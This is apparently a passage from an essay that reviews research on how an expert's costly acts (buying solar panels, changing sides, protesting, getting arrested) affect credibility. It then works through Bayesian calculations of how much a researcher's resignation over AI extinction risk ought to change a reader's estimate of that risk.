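In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people decide whom to learn from partly by watching whether others act on what they say. He called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. For example, a person who says a wild mushroom is safe and then eats it gives much stronger evidence of believing the claim than a person who only says it, because eating the mushroom could be fatal if the claim is false.

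The condition is much the same as in signalling theory, but Henrich was mainly interested in the listeners and how a belief spreads among them. Researchers have mostly used his idea to explain religious commitment. Religions contradict one another, so displays of commitment must often have helped spread false beliefs. If Henrich is right, people will find sacrifices persuasive whether or not the belief behind them is true.

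### Following one's own advice

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Solarize, a campaign that offered group discounts on solar panels in 56 Connecticut towns between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer organiser, often an official, who encouraged other residents to sign up. About two-thirds of the organisers did not buy panels through the programme.

In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (2018), Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues compared organisers who bought solar panels themselves with those who didn't. In a near-final draft of the paper, organisers who bought panels recruited 38% more residents, or about 19 more installations per town. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 34 additional installations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

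Keen organisers might both buy panels and recruit well. To account for this, the researchers compared organisers by whether their roofs were suitable for panels, which depends on shade and structure rather than enthusiasm. They estimated an effect of 27 installations. But organisers who buy panels also learn how the process works and can answer neighbours' questions, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of this practical knowledge from that of displaying belief.

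In an experiment, researchers asked 200 people to read an organiser's appeal and rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install solar panels. The average rating was 5.06 if the organiser had installed panels and 3.97 if not, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations.

In a second experiment, the scenario given to 399 people also had them overhear the organiser say in confidence whether panels were worthwhile. Whether the organiser had panels then shifted average willingness to install them by only 0.4 points, or 0.25 standard deviations. People were much more willing to install panels if the organiser privately believed in them but had none (4.89) than if the organiser had them but privately thought them useless (2.46).

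These participants mainly used the act to work out what the organiser believed, and paid it little attention once they knew. That is close to what outsiders should do, since they learn little from an expert's departure if they are already certain that the expert is worried. The organiser who promoted panels without buying any was the more persuasive of the two, which also suggests that people were not simply punishing hypocrisy. In a third experiment, with 1,206 people, the researchers tested less common habits, such as buying only second-hand goods, and found a smaller average effect of 0.33 standard deviations.

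Climate researchers who use a lot of energy at home lose credibility in a similar way. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes two online surveys that tested this on about 3,000 Americans. In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) repeated the test with 3,646 people. Participants read about a leading climate researcher who gives a talk, advises the audience to save energy and recommends one of six policies. Someone then asks about his home. In one version he has a modest house and efficient appliances, and in the other he has a large house and high energy bills.

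On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's average credibility was 0.51 in the first version and 0.07 in the second. In 2016, the figures were 0.55 and 0.00. His energy use had much less effect on support for his policy, which fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies. For the other, investment in renewable energy, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

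The large fall in credibility comes partly from how the economists and psychologists measured it. They averaged agreement with six statements, including one that the researcher's behaviour matched his advice. Participants had already read whether it did. If everyone had moved from strong agreement to strong disagreement with that statement alone, the score would have fallen by 0.33, three-quarters of the gap they found. Answers to other statements must have changed too, but one of those concerned his sincerity. The average therefore doesn't show whether people thought he knew less about the climate.

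Researchers can recover credibility by changing their behaviour. In a separate survey of 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described a researcher who used to fly around the world or live in a large, wasteful house. If he had since reformed, participants found him about as credible as people in the 2016 study had found a researcher with a low carbon footprint.

The researcher regained about as much credibility from partial reform (fitting efficient light bulbs and adjusting his thermostat) as from complete reform (moving to a smaller house and putting solar panels on the roof). The light bulbs are weak evidence of belief, because someone who cared nothing about the climate might buy them to save money. Participants seem to have judged him on whether his conduct now matched his advice, not on how much he had sacrificed.

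### Changing sides

Mark Lynas, an environmental writer, campaigned against genetically modified crops for years before telling a farming conference in Oxford in 2013 that he had been wrong. People who publicly reverse their position like this can lose allies and standing, so audiences might trust them more. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, cite two experiments from the 1970s that found this effect. In one, people judged a reformed alcoholic a better speaker against drinking than a lifelong teetotaller.

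Lyons and colleagues showed each of 727 American adults one of three excerpts from Lynas's speech. In the first, he only argued for genetically modified crops. In the second, he also listed the beliefs he had given up. In the third, he also explained that he changed his mind after noticing that he defended the science on climate change but ignored the science on crops.

The two accounts of his conversion didn't make Lynas seem noticeably more credible, but each made his arguments seem stronger, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, even though his case for the crops was the same in all three excerpts. The researchers estimate that this increase in perceived strength improved attitudes to the crops by 0.15 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75.

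That figure counts only the effect through argument strength. Adding the other reported effects brings the total to about 0.08 for the second excerpt and 0.13 for the third, both small. The comparison was less clear because 54% of the people who saw the first excerpt also thought that Lynas had changed his mind.

Lyons and colleagues suggest that converts are persuasive because, when they explain why their old beliefs were wrong, they answer objections that listeners may share. If so, an expert who had never changed sides could be nearly as persuasive by raising and answering the same objections. Hinton may persuade people more by explaining what changed his mind about AI than by admitting a mistake.

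Another experiment suggests that audiences do give speakers some credit for conclusions that go against their leanings. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, told 494 Americans about a scientist who studied bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. The scientist either put economic growth first, put public health first or stated no values, and then concluded that the chemical was or was not harmful. Participants rated him from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence and honesty.

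Participants who favoured growth rated a pro-growth scientist 0.82 points lower than one who stated no values if he found the chemical harmless, but no lower if he found it harmful. Participants who favoured public health rated a scientist who shared their priority 0.63 points lower if he found harm, and hardly any lower if he found none. Both groups were more suspicious of a conclusion that suited the scientist, even when they shared his values. This is sensible, because a biased expert's statement is more informative when it runs against the bias. However, the groups were small, and Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory.

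The scientist's finding affected participants' ratings more than his stated values did. They rated him about one point higher if he found harm than if he found none. The chemical may already have had a bad reputation, so the result might not apply to AI. If it did, people who warned of disaster would seem more credible than people who offered reassurance, before the audience had heard what either had given up.

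### Protest and arrest

Scientists who join protests may risk being arrested or losing standing with colleagues. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. Depending on the version, the protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests, and an environmental scientist joined it, endorsed it without taking part, or did not appear in the story.

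The scientist's involvement made no difference to participants' views on drilling. Their answers were about 39 times as probable under the hypothesis that the scientist had no effect as under one that allowed for an effect (a ratio called the Bayes factor). Participants also donated no more of a possible $100 prize to environmental groups when a scientist was involved.

Trust in environmental scientists in general did not change either, with a similarly strong Bayes factor of 38. The evidence that joining the protest left trust in the individual scientist unchanged was weak, with a Bayes factor of less than 2. It also came from comparing joining the protest with endorsing it, so it doesn't show whether people would have trusted the scientist more for staying out altogether.

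Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, compared activist scientists with non-activist ones. In their first experiment, 491 Americans read about one scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and another who gave public lectures and interviews. They rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 out of 7, against 5.65) and slightly more hypocritical. They thought the two were equally honest and sincere, and agreed with their messages about equally.

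The penalty was larger in the second experiment, which had 636 participants. There, the activist had recently been arrested for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or gas, while the other scientist taught classes and organised lectures.

| What participants rated | Arrested activist | Scientist who taught |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 6.24 |
| Hypocrisy (1 to 7) | 2.49 | 1.75 |
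| Concern for the environment (1 to 7) | 5.96 | 6.19 |
| Credibility of the findings (0 to 10) | 6.71 | 8.15 |
| Their own intention to act (0 to 10) | 6.31 | 6.99 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.52 |

The ratings of concern are hard to reconcile with Henrich's idea. Accepting arrest for a cause should be a strong display of belief in it, yet participants thought the arrested scientist cared slightly less about the environment than the one who taught. One possible reason is that the measure also covered whether the scientist acted in the environment's best interests. Someone who thought blocking trains was counterproductive could have said no to this without doubting the scientist's sincerity.

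Participants still thought well of the arrested scientist overall, and some hardly minded the arrest. People who did not consider themselves activists rated the findings 1.8 points less credible when the scientist had been arrested, compared with 0.8 points among self-described activists. The drop in credibility was also smaller among people on the political left and people who trusted science more.

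In a 2024 experiment by Friedman, by contrast, mostly left-leaning students became more worried about climate change after reading about a scientist who had been arrested than after reading about one who taught, and they did not find the arrested scientist less credible. The same act may therefore increase worry in a sympathetic audience while reducing trust in a broader one.

### Why the results differ

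The experts' acts in these experiments give audiences different things to judge. People can compare an expert's practical advice with the expert's own conduct. When an expert changes sides, the audience may hear reasons for the change. When an expert joins a protest, the audience learns which side the expert is on, and people who dislike that side may start to suspect bias.

Kraft-Todd and Attari compared people who followed their own advice with people who visibly did not, whereas Thürmer compared activists with respectable teachers. The solar and carbon experiments may therefore be better evidence that inconsistency reduces credibility than that consistency increases it. If audiences judge AI researchers the same way, leaving may have helped Coxon's credibility less than staying hurts that of colleagues who issue similar warnings.

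A resignation can combine all three kinds of act. Coxon acted more consistently with his warning, gave up work he had done for three years, and urged other researchers to demand change. A reader who focuses on the shares he lost may see consistency, while one who suspects a campaign for regulation may see activism. He would probably face a smaller penalty than the results on arrest suggest, because resigning is legal and doesn't disrupt the public.

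### Whether people confuse sincerity with accuracy

Participants' ratings suggest that people may take proof of an expert's sincerity as proof that the expert is right. Lyons and colleagues measured credibility by asking whether Lynas was sincere, honest, trustworthy, reliable, accurate and expert. The answers were closely related, with an average correlation of about 0.76 between pairs, judging by the scale's reported reliability. Participants rated Lynas 4.89 out of 7 for sincerity and 4.79 for expertise, although he is a writer and not a plant scientist.

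If people judge Coxon in the same way, evidence that he is sincere may also make him seem more expert. But some of the correlation probably comes from how people fill in questionnaires. Attari and colleagues noticed that many participants agreed or disagreed equally strongly with every statement about the researcher. People can also separate the two qualities. In Thürmer's first experiment, participants found the activist less competent but no less sincere.

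People may also be too quick to adopt a speaker's beliefs. In Kraft-Todd's second experiment, participants' average willingness to install solar panels was 2.40 if the organiser privately thought them useless and 5.20 if the organiser thought them worthwhile. That is a large response to a volunteer's opinion, but it may be reasonable, because an organiser can find out what panels cost and save in that town, and the neighbours face much the same choice.

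Audiences would be wrong to follow a researcher's private belief about extinction just as readily, because the researcher has no comparable way to check it. None of these experiments varied the speaker's ability to know the truth, so they can't show whether audiences would take that difference into account.

### Whether people think about those who stay

Another mistake is to judge a danger by the expert who acted while ignoring colleagues who didn't. Participants in these experiments read about one or two people and weren't told how many others had made the same choice, so the results can't show how much weight people would give to colleagues' choices if they knew about them.

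In the Connecticut solar campaign, residents could easily overlook the organisers who had not bought panels through the programme. Eighteen of the 56 organisers bought them and 38 did not, but residents mainly dealt with their own town's organiser. In the 18 towns, they saw one person who had acted on the advice and had no easy way to learn that most organisers elsewhere hadn't. Some of the 38 had unsuitable roofs, so their choices were not strong evidence against solar panels, but a careful resident would still have wanted to know about them.

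### Isolating the effect of a resignation

Polls taken before and after 8 September 2026 could show whether the public became more afraid of AI, but not whether Coxon's resignation was the reason, because other well-known researchers spoke out the same day and the attack on Hugging Face was already public. Even if Coxon's thread changed opinion, a poll could not show whether people were responding to the sacrifice or to the warning.

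Researchers could test how a sacrifice affects an audience by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning and varying only whether its author had kept the job, left after collecting their shares, or left two months before the shares vested. They could then ask separately how sincere the author was, how much the author knew about the danger, and how likely a catastrophe was. If the early departure made the author seem more knowledgeable as well as more sincere, people would be inferring too much from the sacrifice. Telling half of each group how many of the author's colleagues had stayed would show whether that information changes people's answers.

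## How far to update: a worked calculation

Suppose a reader gives R, the hypothesis that the risk is high, a probability of 5%, and then hears that experts have resigned over the danger. The reader's new probability should be anywhere from about 5% to 75%, depending on a few inputs. Nobody has measured those inputs, so the figures below are illustrative. They can show which disagreements matter most, but not how dangerous AI is.

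### One departure and ten

In the running example, a departure has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. This ratio already accounts for the cost of leaving, the experts' motives and their accuracy, because it depends on how much more often worried experts leave than unworried ones, and how much more often experts worry if R is true than if it is false. The reader's odds rise from 1:19 to 1.5:19, which raises the probability of R from 5% to about 7%.

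If ten experts leave and each is an independent witness, the reader multiplies by 1.5 ten times. The combined ratio is about 58, which raises the probability to about 75%. But experts who read the same papers and talk to one another are not independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n equally precise estimates whose errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another are worth

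n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.44, ten experts are worth about two, and no number of experts is worth more than 2.3. A resignation is not a numerical estimate, so the formula is only a rough guide. If ten departures are worth two, their combined ratio is 1.5², or 2.25, and the reader ends at about 11%.

Goldman argued that an expert who would follow another whether or not the other was right adds no evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this is true in general. Goldman's claim could fail if followers are good at choosing whom to follow, since their choice would then be some evidence that the leader is competent.

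The next table starts from the 11% result and changes one input at a time. It leaves out the colleagues who stayed, although counting them could cancel out the ten departures or even turn them into evidence against R.

| Input | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1% | 2% | 20% | 36% |
| Likelihood ratio of one departure | 1.1 | 6% | 2 | 17% |
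| Independent departures that the ten are worth | 1 | 7% | 10 | 75% |

Over these ranges, the result depends most on how independent the departures are, which also determines how much the other uncertainties matter. With ten independent departures, raising the likelihood ratio for each from 1.1 to 2 would raise the final probability from 12% to 98%. The starting probability matters second most, so two careful people can agree completely about what the departures show and still disagree widely about the risk.

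Choosing a sensible likelihood ratio is harder than inventing one. According to *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, people need to understand each hypothesis well enough to imagine the world in which it is true. Here, the low-risk world is harder to imagine. Researchers in that world would still have read *Superintelligence* at school and would still be racing their rivals, so some would resign in alarm. A reader who assumes that no researcher in a low-risk world would be frightened will set the ratio much too high.

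### Three readers

The same resignation should affect people differently depending on what they already know. A reader who starts at 5% and knows nothing about expert opinion moves to about 7%. For a reader who also starts at 5% but knows the surveys, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.07, so she moves to 5.3%.

The second reader may also have expected another resignation. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* gives the rule that people should expect any new piece of information to change their estimate by zero on average. If a resignation would make her more worried, its absence should make her less worried. Suppose she thinks the chance of another alarmed resignation within a year is 97% if R is true and 90% if it is false. If one happens, she should move from 5% to 5.4%. If none does, she should move to 1.6%. The fall is larger than the rise because she thought a year without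 a resignation was much less likely.

Carlsmith describes a similar pattern in worry about AI. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only if companies build human-level systems by a certain date can reasonably expect to become more worried as that looks more likely, and to relax only later. But they can predict only a limited increase in their worry, because their current estimate should already include any large rise they are sure of.

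The third reader has studied the experts' arguments and evidence. If she understands them fully, the resignation tells her almost nothing more about R.

### When the reasons make the expert unnecessary

Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, explains the principle with a detective. Fingerprints count against a suspect because they suggest that the suspect was at the scene. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there during the crime, the fingerprints add nothing. Philosophers say that the suspect's presence "screens off" the fingerprints. In general, C screens off B from A if B on its own is evidence for A, but

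P(A | B and C) = P(A | C)

Yudkowsky (2007) applied this to experts in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts who see those arguments tend to become convinced, so an expert's belief is evidence that good arguments exist. A listener who has examined the arguments no longer needs that evidence, and needs a resignation even less, since a resignation is only evidence of the belief.

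The running example can include this step. Suppose the argument for alarm has an 80% chance of being sound if R is true and a 20% chance if R is false. Suppose also that experts have a 70% chance of becoming worried if the argument is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't. These figures give the same 60% and 30% chances of worry as before. A reader who can tell that the argument is sound should raise their probability of R from 5% to 17%, and one who can tell that it is unsound should lower it to about 1%. Neither reader should update again when an expert resigns.

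Most outsiders can't judge an expert's argument for themselves. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that an argument the listener can't follow is just "mystical syllables", whose credibility depends on who says them. He adds that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's post that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. In that case, even a listener who can follow the argument hasn't seen all of the expert's reasons.

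*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives an example from AI. In the 2000s, some writers argued that AI would suddenly become superintelligent. Their arguments had significant gaps, and a number of people changed their minds years later, after others published counterarguments. A reader who had carefully studied the early case might have wrongly thought she knew all the relevant reasons.

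Partly understanding the argument makes little difference to how much a resignation should move a reader. Suppose she can correctly judge whether the argument is sound three times out of four. If she judges it sound, she moves from 5% to 9%, and a resignation, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, then takes her to 12%. If she judges it unsound, she falls to 3%, and a resignation, with a ratio of 1.5, brings her back up to 4%. She should update on the resignation in both cases because the expert may have seen something she missed.

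Philosophers disagree about how far such a reader should defer. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, holds that people should give the conclusions of someone they consider an equally good judge the same weight as their own. Weatherson replies that this assumes a person's judgement screens off the evidence behind it, which he rejects. If he is right, a reader who has assessed good evidence well still has that evidence when somebody disagrees. But the reader in the example can't tell whether this is one of the three times in four when she is right.

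Elga also says that a listener who defers to an adviser but has evidence the adviser lacks should believe what the adviser would believe with that evidence. A virologist who trusts Coxon completely about AI should therefore ask what he would conclude about extinction if he also knew what she knows about pandemics.

An expert's resignation adds less to the parts of a warning that readers can judge for themselves. Goldman separates the statements in an expert's argument that only specialists can check from those that laypeople can check too. Coxon told Axios that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", as quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Anyone who has worked to a deadline can weigh that argument, so his resignation adds little to it. He also said that AI models were becoming harder to monitor, and most readers have to rely on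 people who work with the models to judge that claim.

### Four hypothetical departures

Four hypothetical departures from the same AI company show how the premises affect the ratio. In each case, the reader again starts at 5% and hears of no other departure.

| Who leaves | Strongest premise | Weakest premise | Likelihood ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer who gives no reason | Sampling | Motive | 1.06 | 5.3% |
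| An engineer who reports a hidden test failure | Novelty | Motive | 2.4 | 11% |
| A known worrier | Motive | Novelty | 1.2 | 6% |
| A known sceptic | Novelty | Sampling | 3 | 14% |

The first engineer leaves quietly, and the reader learns of it from a complete staff list, so the press didn't select the case, but the motive is unknown. If 10% of all staff leave each year for ordinary reasons, and a further 2% of worried staff leave quietly because of the danger, the ratio is only 1.06. An email showing that this engineer left because of the danger would raise it to 2, the highest ratio that even a perfect sign of worry could give.

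The second engineer says that the company hid a failed safety test and names the file that contains the result. Suppose such a failure exists with probability 40% if R is true and 10% if R is false. An engineer would report it with probability 5% if it exists and, by mistake, 0.5% if it doesn't. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 2.4, which is above the ceiling because the report is evidence about the system as well as about the engineer's worry. If investigators find the failed test, the ratio rises to 4 and the reader's probability for R becomes 17%. If they establish that there was no such test, it falls to 3%. Once the reader knows what the investigators found, the engineer's motive and sacrifice give no further evidence about R.

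Coxon's warning was not of this kind. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised him for giving up his shares but called his message less valuable than it could have been. A fuller argument would have given readers more to assess for themselves, though if he had disclosed a hidden test result, they could have checked it more conclusively.

The worrier has predicted disaster for years, so few people doubt the motive, but they learn little from the resignation. If the worrier's probability of resigning is 30% when R is true and 25% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. The sceptic has long called such fears foolish. If the sceptic's probability of resigning in alarm is 3% when R is true and 1% when it is false, the ratio is 3. The sceptic is much less likely to resign in either case, but the resignation would be stronger evidence for R.

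In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applies similar reasoning to foreign policy. Building on a 1985 model by Calvert, she argues that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser can't. Voters seem to reason like this about newspapers. Knight and Chiang's *Media Bias and Influence* (2008) found that endorsements of American presidential candidates had less influence when they matched the newspaper's leaning. Unsurprising endorsements changed the preferences of less than 1% of voters, and surprising ones up to 3%, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008).

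The sceptic's ratio of 3 applies only if the reader chose that sceptic in advance, because reporters can nearly always find somebody who has recently changed sides. The worrier's decision to stay is also evidence. On the same figures, a year in which the worrier doesn't resign has a ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.98 for the sceptic. The worrier staying and announcing that the danger was smaller than they had thought would be stronger evidence of lower risk.

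### Belief and action

Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within roughly 48 hours of Coxon's post, according to Fortune (2026). One post is too little evidence to convince a careful legislator that disaster is likely. But legislators don't have to believe that before they act, because the right decision also depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly or from failing to act.

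Doctors often act on a diagnosis that is probably wrong. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

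For a danger from AI, an inquiry could be the test and a compulsory slowdown the treatment. Suppose a slowdown brings a benefit of 50 if R is true and a loss of 10 if it is false. An inquiry costs 0.2 in the same units, and would lead to a slowdown with probability 70% if R is true and 20% if it is false. If p is the probability of R, holding an inquiry is better than doing nothing when

0.7 × 50p > 0.2 × 10(1 − p) + 0.2

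which is true for any p above about 6%. An immediate slowdown is better than an inquiry only if p is above about 34%.

One departure raises the reader's probability for R from 5% to 7%, which justifies an inquiry even though R is still improbable. Ten departures that carry as much evidence as two independent ones raise it to 11%, which also justifies an inquiry. A reader who wrongly counted all ten as independent would reach 75% and demand a slowdown without an inquiry. Double counting can therefore do more harm when it leads to a drastic measure than when it leads to an inquiry.

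With larger stakes, the resignation may not affect the decision. If a slowdown would bring a benefit of 500, an inquiry is worthwhile whenever R has a probability above about 0.6%. The reader should then have wanted one before anybody resigned. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* likewise argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent investigation.

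A commenter objected that AI companies, governments and universities already take the risk seriously and spend heavily on studying it. That could make another inquiry less useful, though it doesn't make the danger smaller. An inquiry that reviewed the published arguments again might find little, but one with the power to read companies' internal test results could find evidence that outside researchers can't obtain.
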